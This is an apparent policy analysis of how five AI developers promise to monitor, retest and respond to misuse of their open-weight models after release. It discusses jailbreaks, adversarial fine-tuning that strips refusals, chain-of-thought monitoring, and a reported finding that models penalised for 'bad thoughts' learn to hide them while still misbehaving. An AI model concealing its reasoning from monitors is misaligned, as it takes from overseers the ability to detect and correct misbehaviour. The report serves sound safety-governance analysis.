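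Open weights make outside research a better source of information about a model, and Meta expects the extra scrutiny to improve risk evaluation in general. Meta also says it tracks technical developments with peer companies, academics and civil society groups. Neither statement commits Meta to collecting what outsiders find about a particular model. Microsoft also follows research, literature and incidents, but it does so to identify new kinds of risk to add to its list.

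No company promises to test altered versions of its own models, though this would be the most direct check on altered copies that pre-release tests didn't anticipate. Much of the testing would be easy. Public sites such as Hugging Face host fine-tuned versions of popular open models, often labelled with the model they came from. A company could download the most popular ones each month and run its own refusal and capability tests on them. It would find many versions that no longer refuse, as it already expects. It would learn more from finding a version that was better at something dangerous than its own worst-case fine-tuning test had predicted.

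A monthly scan would miss the most dangerous versions, which will stay private, and would be no defence against a competent state or terrorist group. But private versions use methods that often appear in public too, so a scan would still show how fast those methods are improving. Companies have other reasons to look. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that others can fine-tune models to generate child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations don't monitor for it.

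### What the companies leave to those who run the model

Open models often reach users through a deployer, such as a firm that hosts the weights or a programmer who builds an app on them. Deployers see requests that the developer can't. Rao and colleagues cite a study of transparency among developers, which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors the use or passes on what its customers report.

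OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is the clearest case of a company leaving monitoring to the developers who build on its models. In it, OpenAI does not promise to monitor anything after release. It warns developers that they may have to add their own safeguards, and it leaves them two more technical tasks.

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank system messages, which the host of the model can set, above messages from the app's developer, and those above messages from users. A user therefore shouldn't be able to overrule something the host forbids in the system message. Both models generally did worse on tests of this ranking than o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models, although they were about level with it against known jailbreaks. OpenAI concludes that a developer may be less able to stop a jailbreak through the system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini. It says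 developers can fine-tune the models against "jailbreaks that they encounter". A developer has to notice a jailbreak before training against it, so this remedy depends on the developer already monitoring the model.

The other concerns the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI had found that reading this reasoning can help to detect misbehaviour, but that a model directly penalised for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them and still misbehave. It therefore did not directly penalise the gpt-oss models' reasoning, and it hopes that developers will build monitors that read it. As a result, the reasoning can contain false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so developers should filter, moderate or summarise it before users see it. OpenAI's finding also implies that a developer who later trains the model to keep its reasoning clean could make that reasoning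 less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

This is good advice for an honest developer, but OpenAI can't enforce it. The card also contains no instruction to report misuse to OpenAI, so a host that catches hundreds of attempts to get weapons advice from gpt-oss may keep that to itself.

Google takes much the same approach with Gemma. In its 2025 card for Gemma 3, it encourages developers to monitor continuously for bias, using metrics and human review, and to add content safeguards suited to their products. On malicious use, it refers to education, ways for users to flag misuse, and its prohibited-use policy, which doesn't commit Google to checking whether users obey it. This leaves monitoring to developers and reporting to the public, while Google receives the reports. Google may have changed this wording for Gemma 4.

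The other three companies provide tools or information. Microsoft gives developers who build on its models documentation of capabilities, limits and prohibited uses, and warns that some remaining risks will probably need "further evaluation and mitigation" on their part. Meta publishes a guide for developers. Nvidia goes furthest by giving away working software. Besides the guardrails described earlier, it supports Garak, a scanner that runs a growing public collection of attacks against a language model and reports which ones succeed. Nvidia uses Garak as a "highest-priority assessment of models before release". Anyone, including Nvidia, can also run it after release, so it would suit the retesting described above. Simkin and colleagues recommend frequent repetition "as the model evolves", which makes sense for a product under development, but they don't promise to scan a finished model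 again when volunteers add new attacks.

Information in these arrangements mostly flows from developer to deployer. Developers may receive reports through the channels, but only if somebody volunteers them. Rao and colleagues describe the same concern about incident reporting in general, as participants saw few incentives to report. A clause asking commercial hosts of an open model to send the developer a short summary of serious misuse would help, although a permissive licence gives the developer little power to insist. Privacy law and confidentiality agreements with customers would also limit what the hosts could share.

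### The monitoring clauses under the five questions

None of the monitoring clauses is specific, because none has a deadline. Monitoring is supposed to be continuous, so it has no finishing date, but a company can commit to doing it at set intervals and publishing what it finds. For example, Meta could promise to repeat its biological refusal tests on each open release every quarter, using newly published attacks, and to publish the scores within 30 days. That clause would get a yes on all five questions. Meta can already run these tests on its own copy of the weights, and anyone could see if a quarter passed without scores.

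In the table, "action" means the company commits to doing something definite, even if only in outline. Google's row is based on the Gemma 3 documents. OpenAI's gpt-oss card has no row because it assigns monitoring duties only to other people.

| Company and clause | Trigger | Action | Deadline | Public output | Possible once the weights are out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta: watch for cyber misuse across its products | No | Yes | No | No | No |
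| Meta: monitor chemical and biological safeguards | Yes, deployment | Yes, method left open | No | No | Partly, by testing its own copy |
| Microsoft: abuse monitoring under the Product Terms | No | Yes, "as appropriate" | No | No | No |
| Microsoft: channels for reporting concerns | No | Yes | No | Yes, the channels themselves | Yes |
| OpenAI: ways of detecting incidents | No | No, a description | No | No | Partly, through outside reports and "off-platform" review |
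| Google: ways to flag misuse of Gemma | No | Partly, receiving reports | No | Yes, the means of reporting | Yes |
| Nvidia: classifiers and customer checks | No | No, a list of strategies | No | No | No |
| Nvidia: hazard list drawn from incident databases | No | No, a description | No | No | Yes |

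## When each company promises to assess the risk again

After a company learns of a dangerous copy of its model, it then has to test or review the model again to decide whether its release-day judgement of the risk still holds. The clauses that promise this reassessment use either a date or an event as the trigger.

For open-weight models, a fixed date is usually a better trigger for reassessment than an event, because the company can't see most of what happens to downloaded copies and may miss the event. But the released file never changes, so repeating the same tests six months later will give roughly the same result. A retest produces new information only if staff use newer methods, such as a cheaper way to fine-tune the model or better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools, retry and work through long tasks).

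| Company | By date | By event | Deadline after the event | Public result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Screening tests at least every six months | Deeper assessment after a material change in a deployed model's risk profile | None | No promise for retests |
| Meta | None for released models | Report update after a change that alters its earlier assessment | "Promptly" | Yes, the updated report |
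| OpenAI | A decision every six months on whether to update its report, for its most capable models | Report update if the basis for accepting the risk is "materially undermined" | None | Promised only at launch |
| Google, for Gemma | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Nvidia | "Periodically" | When "pre-defined thresholds" are met | None | Risk data goes into model cards |

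### Microsoft's six-month cycle

Microsoft, unlike Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, commits to testing again on a fixed schedule. It runs its screening check, the leading indicator assessment, during pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training (the later training that shapes how a model behaves) and just before deployment. It then repeats the check on models in scope "at least every six months". Microsoft says the purpose is to track progress from fine-tuning and tooling after training.

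That purpose suits open weights, because outsiders keep fine-tuning the model and building tools for it. But Microsoft doesn't specify whose fine-tuning and tools it will test. If it tests only its own improvements, an open model it has stopped working on will get much the same score every time, whereas testing the best methods outsiders have published could reveal a real change in risk. The clause also has no end date. As written, it would require Microsoft to reassess in 2030 a covered model it released in 2026, though Microsoft may not read the clause that way.

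The way Microsoft chooses its tests could make its retest less informative. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. Suppose a model scores 60% on one of them in January. By July its rivals score 85%, so Microsoft switches to a harder benchmark, on which the same model scores 25%. Because the two scores come from different benchmarks, they can't show whether the model has become more dangerous.

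Microsoft then carries out a deeper assessment only if the model is "demonstrating frontier capabilities", which it does not define with a number. If the phrase means abilities close to those of the best current models, an ageing open model will no longer qualify as others improve. There is a decent argument for this, since an attacker would by then prefer a better model. But someone may have fine-tuned the old model to be far better at virology, and benchmarks of general reasoning would probably miss such a narrow gain. Microsoft intends to move the screening towards direct tests of dangerous capabilities as those tests mature, which would help.

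After its first deeper assessment of a model, Microsoft "will conduct" another if there are material changes to the deployed model's risk profile. Its two examples are the ability to fine-tune the model and significant fine-tuning that might affect one of the dangerous capabilities Microsoft tracks.

Giving users the ability to fine-tune a hosted model clearly triggers a new assessment, so Microsoft would have to reassess a model it had previously only hosted if it published the weights. Users can fine-tune a model that is open from its first day as soon as they download it, so this trigger doesn't apply after release.

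Significant fine-tuning is the more useful example for open models, because Microsoft doesn't specify who has to do the fine-tuning. A "deployed model's risk profile" could reasonably include what outsiders have shown the model can do once fine-tuned. Microsoft could reply that an outsider's version is a different model, and the clause doesn't settle this. The promise also covers only "subsequent" assessments. If the screening check cleared a model before release, there was no deeper assessment for a later one to follow.

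Microsoft records in its change log that in February 2026 it adjusted the "cadence" for repeating deeper assessments to align with emerging industry standards, but it doesn't give the old cadence. The current clause sets no interval, so the revision may well have replaced a fixed schedule with a triggering event, which would be a loss for open models.

Microsoft promises to share a model's risk classification and relevant evaluations publicly, but it makes that promise in the passage on the decision to deploy. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether Microsoft had carried out a retest in month six. The retest cycle also covers only models within the framework, which probably leaves out the Phi family.

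### Meta's promise to update its reports

Meta sets no date for reassessing a released model. It promises to update the model's preparedness report "promptly" when a change in circumstances "materially alters our previous risk assessment". Meta would have to reassess the model to know that its assessment had changed, but it doesn't promise to do so. If it never reassesses the model, it owes no update.

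Meta gives two examples that are firmer than the rule. It would update a report if the model "was involved in a major incident", or if Meta deployed the model with more affordances (things a user can do with it), such as by moving from a closed deployment to an open release.

Muse Spark 1.2 seems to have gone from a hosted model to an open-weight one in October. If it counts as Frontier AI, as seems likely, Meta's own example requires an updated report. Meta separately promises a report "in a timely manner" for each closed or open Frontier AI release. Outsiders can partly check whether Meta has kept these promises, because the release and any report are public. They would need to look for a report that discusses attackers who can retrain the model, since a report on the hosted version wouldn't cover that risk. They couldn't establish that a report was late, because Meta doesn't define "promptly"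 or "timely" in days.

The incident example is much harder to check, because Meta doesn't define "major" or "involved".

Neither example covers the gradual improvement of attack tools, which matters for Meta's own cyber threshold. Meta first gives a model simple hacking exercises, in which it must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. If the model's success rate over ten attempts at each exercise stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the cyber risk from intrusion and software exploits as moderate or lower and skips the more realistic tests.

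Suppose an open model reaches 70% in its best category just before release. Treating the exercises as equally hard and the attempts as independent, the chance of success on a single attempt, p, follows from the rate over ten:

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.70, so p ≈ 11.3%

At Meta's threshold of 75%, p is about 12.9%. Scaffolding that adds less than two percentage points to each attempt would therefore take the model over the threshold. Meta does try to draw out the model's full abilities before release, which leaves less room for such gains, but people write new scaffolding all the time. If a model crosses the threshold before a release, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and holds back that deployment until it has run the harder tests. After an open release, Meta has no deployment left to hold back, and it doesn't promise to rerun the exercises to check whether the model has crossed the threshold.

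Meta's list of events that call for a new preparedness report doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns Meta's own releases. If an outside group builds an agent that makes Muse Spark Open better at hacking, only the list's last item, "any other time we deem appropriate", could apply.

When Meta revises the framework itself, it "may choose to reevaluate certain models". The 2026 revision replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for a dangerous model. Meta defines a model that uniquely enables an outcome as its "essential controlling factor", and one that substantially contributes as only "a material factor". A model can therefore count as dangerous more easily under the new standard. One that passed under the 2025 framework might now fail, but Meta is not required to check. Meta also writes that it "may" periodically re-evaluate its mitigations.

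The only assessment Meta promises to make "regularly" concerns the use of frontier models inside the company, where Meta already has the most control.

### OpenAI's six-monthly decision

OpenAI comes closest to writing its triggers down in advance. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For an open model, such a condition might be that a public fine-tune scores higher than OpenAI's own worst-case version, or that an agent built on the model completes a realistic cyberattack without help. Anyone could watch for these events, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the conditions or to check periodically whether they have been met.

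A second clause applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting such a model's risks "has been materially undermined", it will complete a risk assessment and update the model's report "as appropriate". Its examples of what could undermine that basis are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations in OpenAI's own systems, and a serious incident. Of these, only the serious incident could plainly come from a downloaded copy. Retraining by others might count as "further post-training", but OpenAI could fairly say that it meant only its own training.

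The calendar clause looks like Microsoft's at first sight. Every six months OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the report for its most capable frontier models. This obliges OpenAI to make a decision, while Microsoft's clause obliges it to run tests. OpenAI also lists three cases in which it won't consider an update necessary:

- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update
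- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code

The exemption for unchanged capabilities could leave the clause with no effect on an open model, because OpenAI could argue that a model's capabilities stay the same as long as its weights do. That would conflict with its own view that a one-time test gives only a lower bound. If tests can miss abilities that emerge later, the capabilities that matter for risk can change while the weights stay the same. OpenAI doesn't say whether "capabilities" in the exemption includes these later abilities.

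Waiving the update when a better model is a month away makes sense for a hosted service, whose users may soon move to the new model. But people can keep using downloaded copies of an old model for as long as they want. The restriction to "our most capable frontier models" has a similar effect, because a model leaves that group when OpenAI releases better ones. For an open model, this could happen just when outsiders have learned to get the most out of it.

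OpenAI may also run lighter tests "from time to time", for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk profile has changed. These clauses are unlikely to apply to the gpt-oss models, which probably fall below the legal compute thresholds. OpenAI relied on a test before release for those models.

### Google and Gemma

Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, replacing version 3.0, which METR listed the previous December. The overview of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists, among the core components of such frameworks, protocols to detect when a model reaches a dangerous capability level "throughout the model lifecycle". The lifecycle would naturally include the time after release, but the phrase is a general description of what frameworks are for and sets no date or event for this. It is unconfirmed whether the framework's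 detailed commitments cover Gemma.

Gemma 4 would be a good test of such a promise. The model card for *Gemma 4 31B* shows that Google DeepMind released the weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets people modify a model and pass it on. The smallest versions can run completely offline on phones, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page. Google therefore gets no stream of usage data from those copies that might prompt it to reassess the risk, and would have to retest its own copy.

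Google could promise to rerun its dangerous-capability tests on each Gemma model every six months and add the dated results to the model card. Hugging Face hosts the card and keeps a public history of edits, so anyone could check whether Google had kept the promise.

### Nvidia's thresholds and its risk score

Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia periodically reviews its risk assessments and repeats them "if pre-defined thresholds are met". Their four examples are looser triggers than a threshold fixed in advance would be: the technology matures, a component changes significantly, operating conditions change, or a hazard occurs with high severity or frequency. Technology matures all the time, and the operating conditions of a downloaded model differ with every person who installs it, so Nvidia would never stop reassessing if it applied these examples literally. In practice, its staff must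 decide when a change is large enough to require a new assessment, and Nvidia publishes no figure for that.

The next step also assumes that Nvidia controls the product. If a reassessment raises a product's risk class, Nvidia applies the stricter approval rules before it releases the latest version. Simkin and colleagues give the example of a product that moves from transportation to defence, which takes it from MR3 to MR4 and requires a business unit leader's approval. With open weights, a defence contractor can make that move without Nvidia by downloading a model meant for lorries. Nvidia doesn't release a new version in that case, so no one there has to approve the change.

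Nvidia calculates its hazard score as frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability). The score could serve as a threshold, although Simkin and colleagues don't use it as one.

Each factor can take only a few values:

| Factor | Permitted values |
| --- | --- |
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
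| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Each bracket can total only 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so the highest score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The two largest products of the brackets are 16 and 12, so the next highest score is 48 (4 × 12 or 3 × 16). The formula therefore can't produce the sample score of 49.

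A starting score of 48 can produce the sample's final score of 5. Suppose the disinformation hazard in Nvidia's example starts with high frequency (4), intermittent duration (1), instantaneous onset (2), latent detectability (2) and random occurrence (2). The starting score is then 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48. If blocking toxic prompts cuts the frequency to very low (1), rate limiting slows the onset to rapid (1), and a watermark makes the output easy to detect (0.5), the score falls to 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5. This makes 49 seem more likely to be a mistake for 48 than an arbitrary placeholder, though other starting values would also fit.

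The same hazard scores differently once the model is a download:

| Where the model runs | Controls that still work | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behind Nvidia's API | Prompt filter, rate limit, watermark | 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) | 5 |
| Downloaded, without a rate limit | Prompt filter, watermark | 1 × (1 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) | 7.5 |
| Downloaded, without a rate limit or watermark | Prompt filter | 1 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) | 12 |
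| Downloaded by someone who removes everything | None | 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) | 48 |

On Nvidia's scale, losing the prompt filter matters most because it affects frequency, which multiplies everything else. Losing the rate limit matters less because it affects speed of onset, which is only one of the two numbers in the bracket. An open model has no single score. A firm that runs it for its own staff and keeps the filter might score 7.5, while a disinformation group with the same model file scores 48. An honest reassessment of an open model would have to use the last row.

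Worse, the formula ignores how much harm a hazard does. Simkin and colleagues define severity as duration plus speed of onset, with no term for the number of people hurt. A hazard with very low frequency can't score above 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if it is a biological attack. A chatbot that is often rude could score 25, which is 4 for high frequency, times 2.5 for being transient but instantaneous (0.5 + 2), times 2.5 for being easy to detect but random (0.5 + 2). Simkin and colleagues say the relative level of risks across models matters more than the exact figures, but here the formula can rank a rude chatbot above a biological attack. Nvidia does have other tools for extreme risks, including stress tests of frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios. But if it used this score to decide when to reassess, a rare catastrophe would carry little weight.

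An existing Nvidia method could reduce the computing power needed for regular retests. Simkin and colleagues describe accepting a less certain result in exchange for less computation, with 50% confidence to see general trends during development and 95–99% for the figures in a model card. Nvidia could run the 50% version on each open model every few months and the full one only if the trend looked bad. The public might see the results, since data from Nvidia's risk evaluations goes into its model cards, but Nvidia doesn't promise to run these retests or publish their results.

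### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI simulated an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and access to a lot of computing power. For the simulation, it used the reinforcement learning system it uses for its own o-series reasoning models, which is better than what most real attackers have.

In the first part of the attack, OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, which removes refusals. In the second, it trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, it taught the model to use a web browser and added data from human experts. For cyberattacks, it used hacking exercises like those in Meta's first set. OpenAI left out its third tracked category, AI self-improvement, because it saw no plausible chance that such training would raise the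 model to "High" there.

The biology results were mixed. All the tested models scored above the average human expert's 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. On multiple-choice questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, they beat the 80th-percentile expert with a doctorate but not the experts' consensus answers. They did worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures. All the models fell short of the median expert's 42% on 108 open-ended questions from the ProtocolQA benchmark. OpenAI also had scientists write a new test based on 52 unpublished procedures, and no model reached the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4%.

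The cyber version came within three percentage points of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, on hacking exercises outside its training data. No model completed a full attack on any of five simulated networks, even with hints. Those zero scores were reassuring at the time, but they don't measure how close the models came to succeeding. OpenAI added that its cyber results were likely lower bounds, since better scaffolding could raise them substantially.

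OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model for the purpose at the time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the models for OpenAI, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified R1. Then two new open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which made the release easier to justify. On at least one test, the comparison favoured gpt-oss because it had a browser, while the other models had neither a browser nor any adversarial training. Their potential may therefore have been higher than their scores.

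### METR's review of the test

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. It reports receiving 22 recommendations and acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as high urgency.

METR made 17 recommendations, 6 of them high-urgency. According to METR's published table, OpenAI implemented 8 of the 17, including 5 of the 6 high-urgency ones. It implemented 5 of the 7 recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities, 2 of the 6 on additional tests, and 1 of the 3 on other information, but not the one on mitigations. METR says that OpenAI counted 9. The difference is probably the remaining high-urgency item, which METR considered partially addressed.

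METR's figures appear to conflict with OpenAI's totals. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made 5. But if METR made 6 of the 12 high-urgency recommendations, the other reviewers made the remaining 6, which is more than their total. OpenAI probably merged some recommendations or classified them differently. By either count, OpenAI adopted most of the high-urgency recommendations and about half of all recommendations.

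The item METR considered unfinished, its request for clear criteria for when a model reaches "High", is the most important one for later reassessment. OpenAI first answered that the decision is holistic, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it didn't share. METR points out that o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. If a new fine-tune of gpt-oss beat the experts on ProtocolQA, outsiders could measure that, but without the thresholds they couldn't tell whether the model had reached "High" by OpenAI's standard.

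The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't evaluate whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says this didn't alter its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper at OpenAI's request.

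### Whether one early test can replace later ones

The argument for relying on a worst-case test is that it builds in a safety margin. If OpenAI's own training system couldn't raise gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability, a less well-equipped attacker probably couldn't do so for some time. Stronger open models have also come out since, such as Muse Spark Open, which was released 14 months later and has about seven times as many parameters. This argument is fairly strong for gpt-oss, and a full retest in December 2026 might not be the best use of OpenAI's safety staff.

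The test is weaker as a general substitute for reassessment, because the margin shrinks as attackers' tools improve. Better scaffolding could help an attacker without further training. OpenAI counted the model's inability to process images as a limit on its usefulness in a laboratory, but someone could pair it with a separate model that reads images.

The test also covered only one kind of attacker. METR notes that it didn't have to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then releases the new weights. The start-up might intend no harm, but the worst-case test didn't cover this use of the open weights, and it would call for a new assessment.

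As models become more capable, they get closer to developers' risk thresholds. gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's threshold partly because experts still did better on a few tests. A developer whose model is just under a threshold has more reason to reassess it after six months than one whose model is far below, so a clause could tie the date of the next test to the size of the margin.

Reassessing gpt-oss would take less work than the first assessment. OpenAI made the fine-tuned versions for internal use and already has the tests, so if it kept those versions, it could attach the latest agent software and repeat the tests on the simulated networks. OpenAI does not promise to do this in the gpt-oss model card.

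## What each company promises to do when harm is found

A retest or an outside report may show that a released model is helping people do harm. The company then has to judge how serious the case is (triage), find out what happened (investigation), stop it from continuing (containment), tell the people who need to know (notification) and learn from it (review). Triage, notification and review work almost as well for a downloaded model as for a hosted one, and investigation works in part. Containment mostly depends on controlling the model, and the company no longer controls copies that people have downloaded.

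The companies cover these stages at very different lengths. OpenAI gives them about a page, while Microsoft fits all five into one long sentence. Nvidia lists possible measures over two paragraphs. Meta wrote two sentences, one of which makes a commitment. It is unconfirmed whether Google has a response clause that covers Gemma.

### Triage and investigation

Meta says it maintains a "comprehensive global incident response program", which includes identifying incidents from internal and external sources and "reporting critical incidents as appropriate". Meta doesn't define "critical" or describe any step between identifying an incident and reporting it. The change log lists incident response among the additions of April 2026.

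Meta is more specific about reports from its own staff. It is developing a protocol for employees to report, anonymously if they choose, a breach of the framework or a substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. Reports go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who also decide on releases, and the employee gets regular updates. An engineer who found a dangerous copy of Muse Spark Open could use this protocol, but Meta makes no similar promise to outsiders, who are more likely to find one.

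OpenAI follows its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how staff decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Response teams then determine the "root cause, scope, and impact". OpenAI has published only a summary of the plan, without severity levels or response times. The plan uses its own definitions, "optimized for operational decision-making", so an event can presumably count as an incident without reaching the scale of harm used in the rest of the framework, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

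Microsoft has the most useful trigger for open models. It applies when the company "or others" find a serious or critical incident that "may pose" a risk to the public or national security. Including others matters because outsiders will usually be the first to see what a downloaded copy does, and "may pose" is a fairly low bar. But Microsoft decides what is serious, and the clause is part of a framework that probably doesn't cover the Phi models.

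None of these companies says whether it would count harm done with an altered copy of its model as its own incident. A company could reasonably argue either way, because it made the model but somebody else removed the refusals.

OpenAI has a good chance of finding the root cause of harm from an open model, which is one of the three things it investigates. If a security researcher reports that a copy of gpt-oss-120b wrote working malware, for example, OpenAI can run the same prompts on its own copy. If the original refuses every time, the researcher's copy has probably been trained further. If the original complies, the fault was in the release. OpenAI's chances are better still if the researcher also sends the altered weights.

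The scope of the harm is much harder to determine for a downloaded model than for a hosted one. Staff could search a hosted model's logs for similar requests and count the accounts involved. Once a model has been downloaded, they can only look for other public copies with the same alteration, and a site's download counter doesn't show who passed the file on. They depend on victims and the police to learn the impact.

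### What containment can still mean

OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its response teams will "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". Companies normally contain an incident by adding safeguards or revoking access, but OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that it can do neither if determined attackers retrain the models.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The framework probably doesn't cover gpt-oss. The warning is also about determined attackers, while many people who run the model are ordinary developers who would install a corrected version if OpenAI published one. But if the incident plan does cover gpt-oss, "contain" must mean something much weaker than it does for ChatGPT, and OpenAI hasn't explained what.

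Microsoft promises to "apply mitigations and remediation" but gives no examples. In its firmest clause on stopping a model, at the end of the section on mitigations, it says that if it identifies a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices catch up. The clause isn't limited to the period before release. For an open model that Microsoft had already released, though, pausing deployment could only mean taking down the download page and any hosted version. That is worth doing in the first days, when few people have the file, but would achieve little after a year.

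Nvidia's list is the longest and consists mostly of options. Simkin and colleagues write that reducing access "can help limit further harm", that this "can involve" rolling back a model or ending its availability, and that "full market removal or deletion" of the model "can be considered" as a last resort. They also describe safety drills as a way for Nvidia to improve its readiness, which sounds more like current practice, but they give no schedule. They do not write anywhere in the list that Nvidia will take a specific measure in a specific case.

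The list also assumes a service that Nvidia runs. Applied to a file on someone else's computer, the measures become much weaker:

| Measure | Model on Nvidia's servers | Downloaded file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Every user gets the earlier version | Users keep what they have, unless they choose to switch |
| End availability | Requests stop | New downloads from Nvidia's page stop |
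| Safety drills | Staff practise restricting or closing the service | Staff can practise reproducing a fault and warning hosts |
| Warning through the security bulletin | Other developers learn of the hazard while Nvidia fixes its own service | Hosts learn of the hazard, but so do attackers |
| Market removal or deletion | The model is gone, if nobody has stolen it | Other people's copies still work, and Nvidia may have deleted the copy it needs for testing |

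Nvidia could stop all calls to its models on its own developer site, but it couldn't stop people from using copies they had already downloaded. According to *LLM Info*, Nvidia's August 2026 fact sheet on its Nemotron models, four Nemotron 3 models received 65, 52, 12 and 8 million calls on the site over 30 days, 137 million in total. Over a similar period, people and automated systems downloaded files from the 50 most popular Nemotron pages on Hugging Face about 19 million times. The two numbers aren't comparable, because one downloaded copy can answer millions of requests and one developer's software may download the same file every day.

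Simkin and colleagues list rollback and withdrawal among the measures that shorten a hazard. Under the scoring formula discussed earlier, a hazard with the worst value on every factor scores 64. If Nvidia withdraws a hosted model quickly enough to make the hazard transient, the duration value falls from 2 to 0.5 and the score falls to 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 40. For a downloaded copy, the hazard remains permanent and the score stays at 64.

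Meta doesn't mention containment in its incident-response paragraph. Elsewhere, Meta writes that if a model reaches one of the company's thresholds, "mitigations would be required throughout the model lifecycle". Like Meta's clause on modified models, this requirement can only sensibly cover copies that Meta controls.

Meta's framework covers only outcomes that meet four criteria, one of which is that the harm is felt immediately or can't feasibly be remedied. By Meta's definition, a response that starts after such a catastrophe comes too late. An incident program can still help if it acts on near misses, such as a failed attack or a public demonstration. Meta says that near misses and serious incidents inform its list of threats, but it doesn't promise to respond to a near miss involving a released model.

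When a company can't restrict a model, it can still help protect the targets. If someone uses an open model to find a flaw in a popular program, the developer can tell the program's maker, who can fix it for everyone. Meta comes closest to promising this kind of help. It says it will continue to create tools that help defenders keep up with AI-assisted attacks, and gives two benchmarks, AutoPatchBench and CyberSOCEval, as examples. It also has a Llama Defender program for organisations that protect software. These are ongoing efforts that Meta doesn't tie to incidents. They also suit cyberattacks much better than biological weapons, because software can be patched much faster than a population can be protected from a disease.

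### Who gets told

The clauses on warning people about harm are vague about whom the company will tell and when, even though a company can warn people about an open model as easily as about a hosted one.

Meta doesn't say who receives its reports on critical incidents. Microsoft names regulatory authorities and "impacted customers" as recipients, both "as appropriate", and adds that it "may" adjust customer documentation. A firm that runs Phi on Microsoft's cloud is a customer, but someone who downloaded Phi anonymously may not be, and the victim of a scam written with Phi isn't.

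OpenAI analyses whether the law obliges it to report an incident and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". It says it will make any legally required report "within the required deadlines". These deadlines come from statutes and are the only time limit in any of the response clauses. If a harmful copy of gpt-oss falls outside those laws, OpenAI promises only to consider whether to tell anyone.

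The Nvidia paper describes the warning channel that suits open models best. In cases of severe risk, Simkin and colleagues suggest notifying other developers through Nvidia's security bulletin, the public page where the company announces vulnerabilities in its products. Anyone can read it, including people who run Nvidia's models without the company's knowledge. But they say only that notifying developers this way "allows for" a coordinated response, and they don't commit Nvidia to issuing a warning.

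A detailed public warning about an open-weight model can show attackers what works, a risk that ordinary security bulletins mostly avoid. A software company usually publishes a fix before describing the flaw, and the company running a hosted model can block an attack before anyone writes about it. The developer of an open model can't fix every copy first, because old copies will stay in use. Companies therefore have a fair reason to give details only to authorities, large hosts and the makers of affected products. That doesn't excuse silence towards everyone else, because a short notice on the model's download page could advise people to change versions or add a filter without explaining the attack.

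No company promises such a notice, though a specific clause would be easy to write. It could commit the company to posting a notice on the download page within seven days of confirming a serious incident.

### What happens afterwards

After an investigation, OpenAI "takes steps to implement longer-term solutions to address root causes", and it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed" to record lessons. Microsoft is slightly firmer, listing after-action reviews and changes to policy, process and practice as things it does. Neither company promises to publish what it learns. Meta's promise to update a model's preparedness report after a "major incident" is the only clause here that would make a review public, and Meta decides which incidents are major.

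Companies can review incidents involving open models because the reviews take place inside the company. OpenAI couldn't repair the copies of gpt-oss involved in an incident, so a "longer-term solution" to the root cause would have to be a new model, new guidance for hosts or a change in how OpenAI tests.

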